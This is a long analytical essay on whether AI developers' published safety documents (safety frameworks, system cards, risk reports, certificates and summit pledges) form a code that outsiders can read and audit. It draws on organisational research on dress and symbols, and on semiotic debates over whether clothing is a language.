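# Whether AI developers' public signs of safety practice form a code that outsiders can read and audit

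## What AI developers publish about safety, and who has to read it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on severe risks, long safety documents with each new model, periodic reports on the danger their models pose, certificates from outside bodies, and pledges made at international summits. Companies published the first policies on severe risks voluntarily in September 2023. California has since required large developers by law to have such a policy, and the European Union uses similar documents to enforce its AI Act.

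Most people who rely on these publications, such as a hospital considering a chatbot for its patients or a citizen wondering how worried to be, cannot see the full test results, the company's internal debate over whether the model was ready, or the security of the computers that hold it. Regulators can demand more, but they too start from what the company chooses to show.

A *safety signal* is anything a developer shows outsiders to tell them how it handles safety. The organisational researchers Michael Pratt and Anat Rafaeli argued that dress and other physical symbols at work function like a language, with accepted elements and a structure. If safety signals do too, anyone who has learned the code can work out a developer's practice from its documents, and an auditor can hold the developer to them. Otherwise, outsiders may learn very little from the documents, however well produced they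 are.

### The main kinds of signal

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it identifies severe risks, what thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them. Most are *capability thresholds*: levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. According to the excerpts that the evaluation nonprofit METR collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and for a model at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development as well. People turn to a framework to find out what a company means to do about dangers that may not have arrived yet. (Titles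 vary a good deal. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Magic, a smaller developer, an AGI Readiness Policy.)

A *model card* accompanies the release of a particular model and reports its uses, limits, test results and safeguards. Several leading developers publish a longer version called a *system card*. For example, Samadi notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026) that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the company's reasons for releasing the model under its framework. People who read a card want to know what the model can do, where it fails, and why the company thought it fit for release.

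A *risk report* is a periodic document that, unlike a system card, assesses the combined risk from a developer's models. Anthropic issued one in February 2026. Its policy, in the version Samadi describes, calls for a new report every three to six months, covering every publicly released model and certain models that only its own staff use. Each report must describe how the models could cause harm, the test results, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive must approve it.

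A *certificate* is an outside body's statement that it has examined an organisation and found that its arrangements meet a published standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. A certificate shows readers that someone outside the company has examined how it organises its work, but it shows much less about whether a given model is dangerous, because the standard sets requirements for management processes and does not limit what a model may be able to do.

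A *signed pledge* is a public promise that several companies make in the same words, usually at a government's invitation. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Readers can learn from a pledge what a company has promised and which of its competitors have promised the same.

A reader often needs several of these documents at once, and some of the most useful ones are not published. According to Samadi, OpenAI produces one internal report on what a model can do in a dangerous field and another on the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group then assesses the remaining risk, and the company's leadership decides whether to accept it. The public system card reduces all of this to a few statements about capability level, safeguards and reasons for release. An outsider can therefore know which documents a claim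 is based on but be unable to read them.

### What governments ask developers to publish

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces their text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which was held in France in February 2025. They also promise to be open about how they carry it out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Its list omits six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

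California went further with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first law of its kind in the United States. The statute (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must also publish a "transparency report" whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model. This can be a system card or model card that contains the required information. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

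SB 53 is in force, but in November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), described California as still facing basic choices, including which companies the rules should cover and how much detail a framework needs. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which John Bailey compares with California's in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a draft Senate bill would, if passed, override state AI laws.

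The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document attached to a binding law. Companies that build general-purpose models have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the code in three chapters. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) is the most relevant here, and it applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also publish summaries of both, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

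The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models fall in the highest risk class, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

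### The readers and their decisions

Regulators have to decide whether a developer has met its obligations and whether to ask for more. They also see more than other outsiders do. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months by default, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. Regulators may also follow up on what they read in public by questioning the developer. According to Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the European Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 to ask how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

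Independent raters score the companies' public documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each of the 780 judgements. The overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. Raters must repeatedly decide how much a sentence commits the company to. This is difficult because most of the frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps such as pausing development, and raters have to judge whether a pause that a company "may consider" counts as a commitment at all.

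Business customers must decide whether to build on a model and for which purposes, and they may inherit legal and operational risks from the developer. The EU Code has a separate transparency chapter partly for their sake, under which signatories document their models for companies that integrate the models into products. The other signals are less useful to customers. The hospital with its chatbot mainly wants to know how often the model gets a dose wrong, and a framework about biological weapons and loss of control will not help much with that.

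Ordinary users decide whether to use a product and what to entrust to it, and as voters they have a say in how closely the state supervises its maker. A little of what SB 53 requires is plainly for their benefit: every transparency report must list the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the languages it supports and a way to contact the developer. Few users are likely to read a whole system card. Most probably learn of safety signals from a news story about a rating or a pledge, after someone else has done much of the interpreting.

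### Readable, reliable, auditable

If a man in a gas company's uniform rings the doorbell and asks to see the meter, everyone in the street will recognise the uniform and agree on what it means. But an impostor can buy or steal one and look the same, so a householder who wants to be sure has to phone the gas company and ask whether the man works there.

The uniform is *readable* because informed readers interpret it in the same way. Whether it is *reliable* depends on how many impostors wear it. A safety signal is reliable if it differs between developers whose practice differs. The meter reader's claim is *auditable* because an independent party can check it against evidence the meter reader does not control. People who discuss AI companies' disclosures often call all three properties "transparency", but a signal can have one and lack the others.

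A signal can be readable but unreliable. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve published frameworks, so their presence cannot distinguish the careful developers among those twelve from the careless ones, even if every reader understands the provisions identically and every word in them is true. Differences in the text are not enough either. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, so a developer may score high because it writes well or low because it documents less than it does.

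A sign can also track good practice without having an agreed meaning. SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the developers with the most thorough testing also redacted the most, because they had found more that is dangerous to print, the amount of redaction would track good practice quite well. But without an agreed convention for interpreting redactions, one reader would take a blacked-out page as a mark of care and another would take it as evasion.

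The comparison with the uniform is less apt for auditing. A householder can check the man at the door by telephoning the gas company, because he has no control over its staff records. When an AI developer makes a claim about its own practice, it ran the tests and holds the results, so anyone who checks with the developer is relying on the party that made the claim. SB 53 addresses a small part of this problem by requiring a developer that redacts a document to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the full version for five years, though that version stays in the developer's hands.

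Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law's general approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to check, though they may not be able to check much. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told European leaders that the most demanding duties under the EU's rules depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about evaluation results and the amount of computing power a company uses. Computing power is probably harder to check, because an outside laboratory with access to the model can rerun a capability test, but an inspector would most likely need records from the developer, or from the company that rents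 it the machines, to establish how much computing went into training.

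## Pratt and Rafaeli on organisational dress and symbols as a language

Anat Rafaeli and Michael Pratt developed the idea that a uniform works something like a word in three articles they wrote together between 1993 and 2001. They started with clothes in general, then studied a hospital unit where dress meant several things at once, and ended with a broad claim about physical symbols at work. Their theory is about workplaces, so it applies to AI developers' safety documents only by analogy, and parts of the analogy fit badly.

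### Attributes, homogeneity and conspicuousness

In *Tailored Meanings* (1993), Rafaeli and Pratt described organisational dress along three dimensions. *Attributes* are the features of the clothes themselves, such as colour, material and style. A chef's jacket is white, thick and double-breasted. *Homogeneity* is how alike the members dress, which is high among an airline's cabin crew and low among the staff of most universities. *Conspicuousness* is how much the clothes stand out from what other people wear, as a traffic warden's fluorescent jacket does. An organisation's members can dress alike without being easy to spot, as when every lawyer at a firm wears a dark suit.

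Rafaeli and Pratt linked these dimensions to compliance, legitimacy and image. A police uniform, for example, makes officers easy to identify, which gives them a reason to follow the rules of the job (compliance). Drivers accept that someone wearing it may stop their cars (legitimacy). What people think of the uniform also affects what they think of the force (image). A force that changed from blue shirts to combat trousers would probably make a different impression, even if its officers behaved as before.

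The 1993 article is a work of theory. Smith, Chandler and Schwarz (2020), in *Uniformity*, note that managers typically expect uniforms to bring a net benefit and that theorists, including Rafaeli and Pratt, agree almost unanimously, but that there has been little empirical work on the effects. They also explain that it is hard to build a brand on a service, because one visit to a bank or a hotel differs from the next and customers cannot inspect a service as they would a car. Uniforms appeal to service companies because they give customers something to see. A framework or a system card does the same for a developer's safety practice, but it may not have the effect the developer hopes for.

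### The dispute over nurses' clothes

Pratt and Rafaeli (1997), in *Organizational dress as a symbol of multilayered social identities*, studied a rehabilitation unit in a large hospital, where people disagreed over what the nurses should wear. Both the unit and the nursing profession had what Pratt and Rafaeli call hybrid identities, meaning roughly that each was more than one kind of thing. This could lead to disagreement about dress because a rehabilitation unit belongs to a hospital, but its patients are preparing to live outside one. Someone who thinks of it mainly as a hospital ward may want its nurses to look clinical, while someone who thinks mainly of the patients' return home may want them to look less clinical. Pratt and Rafaeli found that members of the unit used dress to express and negotiate questions of identity, and that its meanings varied with the issue at hand and often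 contradicted one another. Their data were qualitative, so the study can show what dress meant to the people involved but not how common such disputes are.

Presumably everyone in the unit knew what a nurse's uniform usually means, so knowing the code better would not have ended the argument. Similarly, a regulator and a rater could both be well informed about a safety framework and still disagree about what it means, because they want different things from it.

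A uniform can also mislead people who interpret it correctly. *Boundary spanning and identity work in the clinical research delivery workforce* (2021) is a qualitative study of nurses, midwives and other health professionals who work on clinical research in Britain's National Health Service. Many who had worn uniforms as clinicians felt that wearing one in the research job preserved their standing with colleagues and patients, and it could help people trust them. But one research nurse soon stopped wearing one because people kept assuming that anyone in uniform worked on the ward. Although the uniform accurately reflected the nurse's training, it misled people about the nurse's current job. A certificate for a developer's management processes could similarly mislead a customer who took it as a judgement on the model.

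### Physical symbols as a language

Pratt and Rafaeli (2001), in *Symbols as a language of organizational relationships*, extended the argument from clothes to physical symbols in general. They argued that these symbols have accepted elements and a structure, much as a language has words and grammar. In a courtroom, the elements might include the judge's robe, the raised bench and the flag. Their arrangement also matters, because a robe hanging in the corridor gives nobody authority over the courtroom.

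They also held that people socially construct the meanings of symbols. A black robe looks judicial because judges wear it, and if courts adopted green robes, green would come to look judicial. Pratt and Rafaeli cite a 1995 essay on the iron ring that many Canadian engineers wear on the little finger as a reminder of their professional obligations. Other Canadian engineers recognise it at once, but most people see a plain ring, and even an engineer cannot tell from it whether the wearer's designs are safe.

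Pratt and Rafaeli thought physical symbols were well suited to messages about relationships, such as who has authority over whom or who belongs to the group. People find it awkward to say such things aloud, and a large corner office shows authority without anyone having to mention it. Symbols, like words, can also convey something unintended. The article appeared while many American offices were relaxing their dress codes, and it cites a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* piece that included the question "Will the client wear a tie or a T-shirt?" An adviser who guesses wrong may seem stiff, or careless of the client, without meaning to.

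Dress had many meanings in the hospital study, but that alone does not count against comparing it with language, because many words have several meanings too. A listener who hears "bank" can tell from the rest of the sentence whether the speaker means the edge of a river or a place to keep money. This is possible only because sentences have a structure that narrows the choice of meanings. If physical symbols are a language in more than a loose sense, their structure must also narrow the choice, and critics of the idea that clothing is a language doubt that it can.

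### From clothes to buses and offices

Rafaeli and Pratt later edited *Artifacts and Organizations*, a book of research on a much wider range of what organisational researchers call *artifacts*. Dress is one artifact, and the book's examples include office decoration, business cards, cartoons on the wall, the names of organisations, buildings, processes and contracts. Contracts and processes are closer than dress to safety frameworks, which are also written and lay down procedures.

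In *Emotion as a Connection of Physical Artifacts and Organizations*, Rafaeli and Vilnai-Yavetz (2004) distinguished three aspects of an artifact so that researchers could compare people's reactions to things as different as a contract and a building. *Instrumentality* is how the artifact helps or hinders people's tasks, *aesthetics* is the reaction it produces through the senses, and *symbolism* is the associations it brings to mind.

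They drew the distinction from interviews with several groups of people about green buses. According to Vilnai-Yavetz and Rafaeli's *Managing Artifacts to Avoid Artifact Myopia*, Israel's national bus company was under pressure from competitors and had begun to paint its buses dark green. Managers chose the colour as a symbol of environmental friendliness. *The Interpretation of Design-Based-Cues* (Eisenman, Frenkel and Wasserman, 2019) summarises the public's reactions. Some people found the buses beautiful, others found them ugly, and some thought them hard to see and therefore unsafe. The colour reminded people of nature, as the managers had hoped, but also of hospitals, military uniforms, terrorist groups and garbage trucks. Some thought the colour was bad for the environment, because a dark bus in a hot country would waste energy on air conditioning.

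The interviewees also volunteered feelings about the buses, and these feelings carried over to the company. Similarly, a reader who finds a safety document evasive, or is impressed by its candour, may form a view of the whole developer from it.

Vilnai-Yavetz, Rafaeli and Yaacov (2005), in *Instrumentality, aesthetics, and symbolism of office design*, interviewed employees about their offices and surveyed 148 office workers. The survey answers were consistent with instrumentality, aesthetics and symbolism being three separate dimensions, which gives some quantitative support for distinguishing them. Someone may therefore like the look of an office and find it a poor place to work. Eisenman and colleagues give the example of an office partitioned with potted birch trees, which were pleasant to look at and suggested that the company cared about the environment, but did not keep out the noise.

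A system card has all three sides as well. Its instrumental side is that it may help a hospital decide which tasks to give a chatbot. Its length and layout make an impression before anyone reads it, and its graphs and technical terms may remind a reader of careful science. These last two effects don't depend on the card being useful, so the hospital could be impressed by a long, attractive document that omits how often the model gets a dose wrong.

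Eisenman and colleagues think designed objects are less likely to settle into one accepted meaning than researchers tend to assume, because people interpret each cue in several ways and offices contain many cues that change over time. This poses a problem for the idea of accepted elements. At Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, designers meant a luxurious ceremonial space to give the ministry high status, but the staff came to see it as a waste of public money. The argument is conceptual, and many of its examples come from that one ministry. Still, the staff did reach a common interpretation, though it was the opposite of the one the designers wanted.

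### The 1993 dimensions applied to safety documents

The three dimensions of dress can apply to safety signals if we treat a developer's publications as its dress. The attributes of a safety framework would then include its length, the dangers it covers, the number of capability thresholds and the strength of its wording.

Homogeneity is harder to apply to AI developers, because Rafaeli and Pratt were describing the members of a single organisation. The nearest equivalent is how similar one developer's system cards are from model to model, which matters to anyone checking whether a new model is more dangerous than the old one. If the developers are instead treated as members of an industry, the Seoul commitments are as homogeneous as a uniform, since every signatory accepted the same words. The safety frameworks are less homogeneous, because they share a general outline but each company wrote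 its own.

The most conspicuous signal is probably a pledge at an international summit, with ministers and cameras present. The confidential summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are at the other extreme, though they may well contain more information than the pledge.

The comparison with dress also shows a conflict between making signals readable and making them reliable. As members of a group look more alike, outsiders can recognise them more easily but have more trouble telling good members from bad ones. Food labels avoid this problem because every packet has the same layout but its own numbers. Safety documents could too, if developers measured the same things in the same way.

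Compliance, legitimacy and image also have equivalents in AI safety practice. Clothes can affect the wearer as well as the audience. In *Navigating by attire*, Rafaeli, Dutton and colleagues (1997) studied the everyday clothing decisions of female administrative employees in a university business school and found that the effort these women put into dress helped prepare them emotionally for their jobs. A safety framework could likewise change behaviour inside the company that publishes it, for instance by giving an engineer a public rule to cite in an argument over a release date. It could also make the developer look more legitimate to regulators and improve its image with customers.

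A company can gain legitimacy from a policy it does not follow. Organisational researchers call this gap between formal policy and practice *decoupling*. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", which Pratt and Rafaeli cite in their 2001 article.

### Where the analogy strains

Pratt and Rafaeli's theory of symbols as a language concerns relationships in organisations, whereas developers write safety documents largely for people outside. The difference is partly one of degree, since customers also look at uniforms and the passengers on the green buses did not work for the bus company. But Eisenman and colleagues point out that people who share a workplace see one another's reactions to it and talk about them, and so arrive at joint interpretations. Most outsiders lack this advantage. A regulator in Brussels and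 a hospital manager in Ohio who read the same system card are unlikely ever to discuss it, so they may need a rater or a standards body to settle the meaning of its terms.

Research on the symbols that organisations direct at outsiders suggests a more calculating sender than the nurse deciding what to wear. Schnackenberg, Bundy and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalizing on categories of social construction*, review work on how organisations use symbols to change the meaning of their actions and intentions, partly to gain a competitive advantage. A developer with a model to sell is closer to this kind of sender than to the nurse. But the research does not provide a ready-made code for interpreting the developer's documents, because Schnackenberg and colleagues find a good deal of theoretical confusion in it, including over what symbols mean.

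Changes to documents are also easier to miss than changes to uniforms. If a police force changes its uniform, everyone on the street can see the change. A developer can rewrite its safety framework and keep the title, and a reader who learned a year ago what the title stood for may not notice.

The most important difference is that safety documents contain factual claims. An impostor can deceive people by wearing a gas company's jacket, but the jacket contains no statement that an auditor could check. A system card may include the claim that a model stayed below a capability threshold in testing, which is true or false whatever associations readers bring to it. An auditor with the right access can check such claims against the test records.

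It is also less clear what the comparison with language adds when the documents are already in English. The theory is useful here only if the specialised terms and the different kinds of document have their own shared meanings and rules of combination. If OpenAI reports that a model has reached its "High" level and that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, any reader of English can follow the sentence. But to know how worried to be, the reader also needs to know which test results put a model at "High", how much reduction OpenAI counts as sufficient, and whether another developer would use the words in the same way.

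## What a set of symbols needs before it counts as a grammar

People who call a set of symbols a language may mean only that everyone recognises the symbols, or they may mean that anyone who knows the symbols can understand new combinations of them, as English speakers do with almost every sentence they hear. Readers of AI developers' safety documents often need to understand new combinations, because a new model may come with a mix of documents, test results and promises that nobody has seen together before.

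### Vocabularies, fixed codes and grammars

A *vocabulary* is a set of signs that readers recognise, each with an agreed meaning. A tourist who has memorised two hundred Italian words has a vocabulary. The tourist can get bread or a doctor by saying the word, but will not understand a baker who answers in a sentence.

A *fixed code*, such as traffic lights, is a list of complete messages, each with its own signal. In Britain, red means stop, amber alone also means stop, and red and amber together mean that the light is about to turn green. Drivers have to learn the combined signal separately because nobody could work out its meaning from those of red and amber. If a fault lit red and green together, drivers would assume the light was broken rather than look for a new message.

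The Italian philosopher Umberto Eco, in *A Theory of Semiotics* (1979), describes an even simpler code. When the water behind a gate rises too high, a buoy triggers an electric signal, and a device at the other end of the wire responds by opening the gate. There are only two possibilities, signal and no signal, and the engineer has settled in advance what happens in each case. (Capability thresholds are supposed to work rather like this, with a worrying test result in place of the high water and stronger safeguards in place of the open gate.)

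A *grammar* is a set of rules for combining signs that lets a reader work out the meaning of a combination they haven't seen before. Few people have seen the sentence "The bishop sold her trombone to a dentist", but English speakers can tell that the dentist now owns the trombone. If "bishop" and "dentist" swap places, the words are the same but the bishop is the new owner.

Writers who compare clothes with language often claim that clothes have a grammar too. An essayist in The New York Review of Books argued that dress has a vocabulary and a grammar, and that different places have different languages of dress, some as close as Dutch and German and others as isolated as Basque. According to Oregon State University's *Semiotics/Communication Perspectives*, a course page that reproduces a textbook account of the debate, Fowles proposed in 1974 that fabrics and colours are the sounds of this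 language, garments its words and outfits its sentences. Pairing off the parts in this way is much easier than stating the rules, which would have to explain, for instance, how the meaning of a tweed jacket changes when the wearer adds football shorts.

The French critic Roland Barthes also looked for a grammar of dress, as Rocamora and Smelik note in *Thinking Through Fashion*. Barthes distinguished the garment from pictures of it and from the words magazines use to describe it, and he studied the words. Readers of those magazines are in much the same position as readers of a system card, who have a developer's description of its safety practice but cannot inspect the practice.

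### Selection and combination

In *Two aspects of language and two types of aphasic disturbances* (1956), the linguist Roman Jakobson distinguished two operations in language. *Selection* is choosing a word from a set of alternatives, and *combination* is arranging the chosen words in a sequence. A speaker who says "the man has a cat" has selected "cat" where "dog" would also have fitted, and has ordered the words so that the man is the owner.

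Selection affects meaning because listeners know what the speaker could have said instead. If a surgeon tells a patient that the operation went "adequately", the patient will notice that the surgeon did not say "well". Readers of a safety framework make a similar comparison when a company writes that it "may" pause development, since it could have written "will".

Jakobson used the distinction between selecting words and combining them to explain two kinds of aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. According to an article in Studio International (1975), patients with what he called similarity disorders have trouble selecting and substituting words but can still combine them fairly well. In contiguity disorders, patients' combinations become more and more chaotic. Since one ability can fail while the other largely survives, a set of symbols could likewise offer plenty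 of signs to choose from but have no rules for combining them.

### McCracken's experiment with slides

The Canadian anthropologist Grant McCracken used Jakobson's two principles, selection and combination, to judge whether clothing is a language. His argument in *Culture and Consumption* (1988) starts from a study by another anthropologist, Roger Neich, who applied structural linguistics to Papuan costumes. According to FutureLearn's *Is fashion a language*, McCracken thought the two principles together explain how a whole community can share a language while each speaker can still say endlessly different things.

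McCracken showed participants slides of contemporary clothes and examined how they interpreted them. Neither Oregon State University nor FutureLearn reports who the participants were, how many took part or how often they gave each kind of answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people interpret clothes than of how often they succeed.

When an outfit was familiar, participants answered at once, usually in a word or two, such as "businessman", "housewife", "hippie" or "wealthy". They recognised a social type from the whole outfit, without reading it garment by garment. People cannot understand most sentences this way, because they need to know which words the speaker chose and in what order.

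Participants had more trouble when the clothes did not belong together. Many based their interpretation on the most noticeable feature, such as a strong colour, while others tried to explain the mismatch. *Is Clothing a Language* (2017), a set of lecture notes from College of the Holy Cross, gives the example of a participant who suggested that the wearer used to be a businessman, hence the jacket, but had lost his job, hence the trousers and shoes. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on an invented life story, and another viewer could decide that the man had dressed in the dark. With a sentence, the rules lead most listeners to the same interpretation.

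Participants could not interpret the most unusual outfits at all. McCracken concluded that even a little freedom to combine garments "created not discourse, but confusion". Clothing failed to communicate when it was most like language, since a grammar is meant to let people make and understand new combinations. He thought people look at clothes "not for a new message, but for an old one fixed by convention". On this view, clothing is a code of ready-made messages, best at conveying categories that a culture already has, such as age and sex.

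A trench coat by the fashion label Vetements fits McCracken's view. The coat, from the spring/summer 2016 collection, was printed with the word "Polizei", and FutureLearn reports that police in Stuttgart arrested a buyer for wearing one, because it could pass for a police uniform. Someone who knew the label might have understood that the word no longer had its usual meaning, but the officers still read it as "police".

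One weakness in McCracken's evidence is that some of the confusing outfits may have been the equivalent of jumbled sentences. English speakers are also baffled by "trombone the sold dentist her", but that doesn't mean English lacks a grammar. A fair test would have needed outfits that were new but well formed. McCracken could answer that people produce new, well-formed sentences all day without effort, so if clothing had a grammar, he should have found plenty of new outfits that everyone understood. I think this is a strong answer for fashion but a weaker one for uniforms, which have written rules.

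Another objection concerns the model of communication behind the experiment, in which a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it. Barnard (2021), in *Fashion as communication revisited*, argues that this model has three major problems when applied to fashion. The model suits safety documents better than clothes, because a developer publishes a safety framework to tell somebody something, whereas people often put on a jacket because it is cold.

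### Loose coding and context

The sociologist Fred Davis agreed with McCracken that clothing is not a language, but described its code as looser than a list of fixed messages. In 1985 he wrote that clothing styles amount to "something approximating a code", though one very unlike cryptographic codes and unlike the rules of speech and writing. FutureLearn's *The particularities of the "fashion code"* says that Davis drew on Eco to develop the idea in a 1992 book and called clothing a "quasi-code".

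Davis thought that the meaning of clothes depends heavily on who wears them, when and where. Guests at a funeral and guests at a cocktail party will interpret the same black dress differently. The meaning also depends on who is looking. When women wore jackets with exaggerated shoulders in the 1980s, some observers thought they were claiming a masculine style and others thought they were mocking it.

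Viewers deal with this uncertainty by what Davis, following Eco, called *undercoding*. Without reliable rules of interpretation, they infer a rough overall meaning from cues such as gesture, facial expression and setting, often without noticing. A reader who infers that a company is careful because its system card is two hundred pages long is undercoding, since no rule connects length with care.

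Clothes can carry meaning even when their code is loose. Davis observed that wearers tend to draw on the same images, so others usually understand the general meaning. He also treated the uniform as a clearer case than most clothing. But people can understand the general meaning and still disagree sharply. A hippie might grow long hair as a sign of sexual liberation, and passers-by might see it as a perverse confusion of the sexes. Both would recognize a challenge to convention, but that would not settle whether they ought to approve of it.

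If what clothing means depends on context as much as Davis thought, McCracken's slides may have caused some of the participants' confusion, because a photograph removes most of the setting, along with the wearer's voice and movements. In the street, they might have seen the man in the odd jacket climb out of a van full of theatre costumes and understood why he was wearing it.

### The case for a smaller grammar

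The best defence of Pratt and Rafaeli's position is that a system can have a real grammar even if it can express very little, so workplace symbols do not need to match the range of speech. Anyone who has been to school can read the number 48,213,907, probably for the first time, because they know the ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place. Digits combine by rule even though nobody can use them to tell a joke or apologise.

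Some organisational dress works the same way. In most of the British Army, three chevrons on the sleeve mean a sergeant, and a cap badge shows the wearer's regiment or corps. A recruit who has learned both can identify a sergeant in the Royal Engineers without having met one. Because the chevrons and the badge give separate information, the recruit can interpret each on its own and then combine them. McCracken's participants failed to do this with unfamiliar clothes.

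*Grammatical Models of Organizational Processes* (1995) also applies grammar to work itself. Its method lists elementary actions, called moves, and specifies how they can combine into a process. For a shop that accepts returned goods, the moves might be to check the receipt, inspect the goods and give the refund, with a rule that the refund never comes before the inspection. This supports the claim that organisations can have grammatical structure without speech. It gives less support to the claim about meaning, because the rule sets which sequences staff may follow without defining what any of them signifies to a customer.

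Eco's broader definition of a code also helps Pratt and Rafaeli's case. For Eco, a code exists wherever a society has conventions that let people pair expressions with contents. An expression can be a single sign or a much larger unit, so a whole outfit or a whole document could count as one. People who recognise a businessman at a glance by his outfit are therefore using a code in Eco's sense, even though they have not broken the outfit into parts.

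The defence succeeds for a modest version of the theory. Workplace symbols can have a grammar when someone has decided what each element means, kept the elements separate and taught the rules to the people who need them. An army can order all of this, but competing companies have no shared authority to do so unless a regulator or standards body takes on the job.

### Three tests of readability and one of reliability

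Safety signals need not be as flexible as English for outsiders to understand them. They do need to pass three tests.

The symbols must have a *shared vocabulary*, meaning that different developers should use the same term for the same facts. If two companies got identical results from identical models but only one called its model "high risk", readers could not use that term to compare them. Knowing what kind of thing a word refers to is not enough. According to *Dictionary Dressings*, a lexicographer defines a garment by its physical characteristics and practical functions, so a dictionary can explain what a trench coat is without explaining what people mean by wearing one. Similarly, readers may all know that a safety framework is a policy on severe risks but disagree about what having one shows about a company.

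A grammar also needs *rules of combination*. A developer might have a certificate for its management processes, a safety framework with strict thresholds, and a system card that omits the results for one of those thresholds. Rules of combination would let readers determine whether the missing results cancel the reassurance from the certificate and the framework. Otherwise, each reader has to guess whether the company ran out of time, the results were too dangerous to publish, or the results were bad.

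*Agreement among readers* is a separate test, because the people who use the documents may ignore written rules or apply them differently. A researcher would give the same documents to several informed readers, keep them from conferring, and compare their interpretations. Agreement alone does not show that the symbols form a grammar. McCracken's participants easily recognised hippies and businessmen, but they needed only a stock of familiar types to do so. A fixed code may be good enough for a reader whose questions never change, but it is less useful when a developer releases a new kind of model with a danger that the code's designers did not foresee.

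The fourth test is reliability, meaning whether the signal varies with practice. Suppose that 90% of careful developers send a certain signal and 30% of careless ones do. A reader who starts out giving a developer a 50% chance of being careful should raise that to 75% on seeing the signal, or lower it to about 13% if the signal is absent. But if 90% of careless developers also send the signal, seeing it should leave the reader's estimate at 50%, however well everyone understands it.

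This test is the hardest of the four to carry out. Anyone can compare documents, but a researcher needs some independent knowledge of the practice to find out whether the documents vary with it.

A sign can also become less reliable as it becomes easier to read. According to the College of the Holy Cross notes on his study of punk, the British sociologist Dick Hebdige argued that punks wanted their style to make no sense to conventional people. Then companies began to sell it, and the public learned to recognise it. A ripped shirt and safety pins must then have been a poorer guide to who belonged to the subculture, since anyone could buy them.

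### An impostor and an eccentric

An impostor who cannot fly a plane can still pass every test of readability by wearing a perfect airline captain's uniform. Everyone in the terminal knows what the stripes, wings and cap badge mean, the items fit together according to the airline's rules, and a hundred passengers would all agree that the wearer was a captain.

Eco described the study of signs as, in principle, the study of everything that people can use to lie. An impostor in a pilot's uniform can fool passengers only if they know what the uniform means. Similarly, an AI developer could copy the industry's best safety framework word for word and never run the tests it describes. Experts who study the text would not detect this, because the text itself has nothing wrong with it.

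An honest developer could test its models thoroughly but describe the results only in terms it invented. It might call one model "settled", the next "unsettled at the second ring", and a third "settled, with reservations about the harbour". If it uses these terms with complete consistency, the wording will change, as it should, whenever tests find more danger or the company adds a safeguard. But a regulator reading one of these documents for the first time can't tell whether "the second ring" is a reason to stop the release, and nobody can compare the company with its competitors.

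The eccentric developer could quickly solve much of its problem by publishing a glossary whose definitions refer to tests other people can understand. The impostor already has an excellent glossary, and editing it further would not make the framework more reliable. Until the eccentric developer explains its terms, however, an outsider cannot distinguish it from a company that invents obscure language to hide poor results.

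## Safety frameworks: shared terms and different meanings

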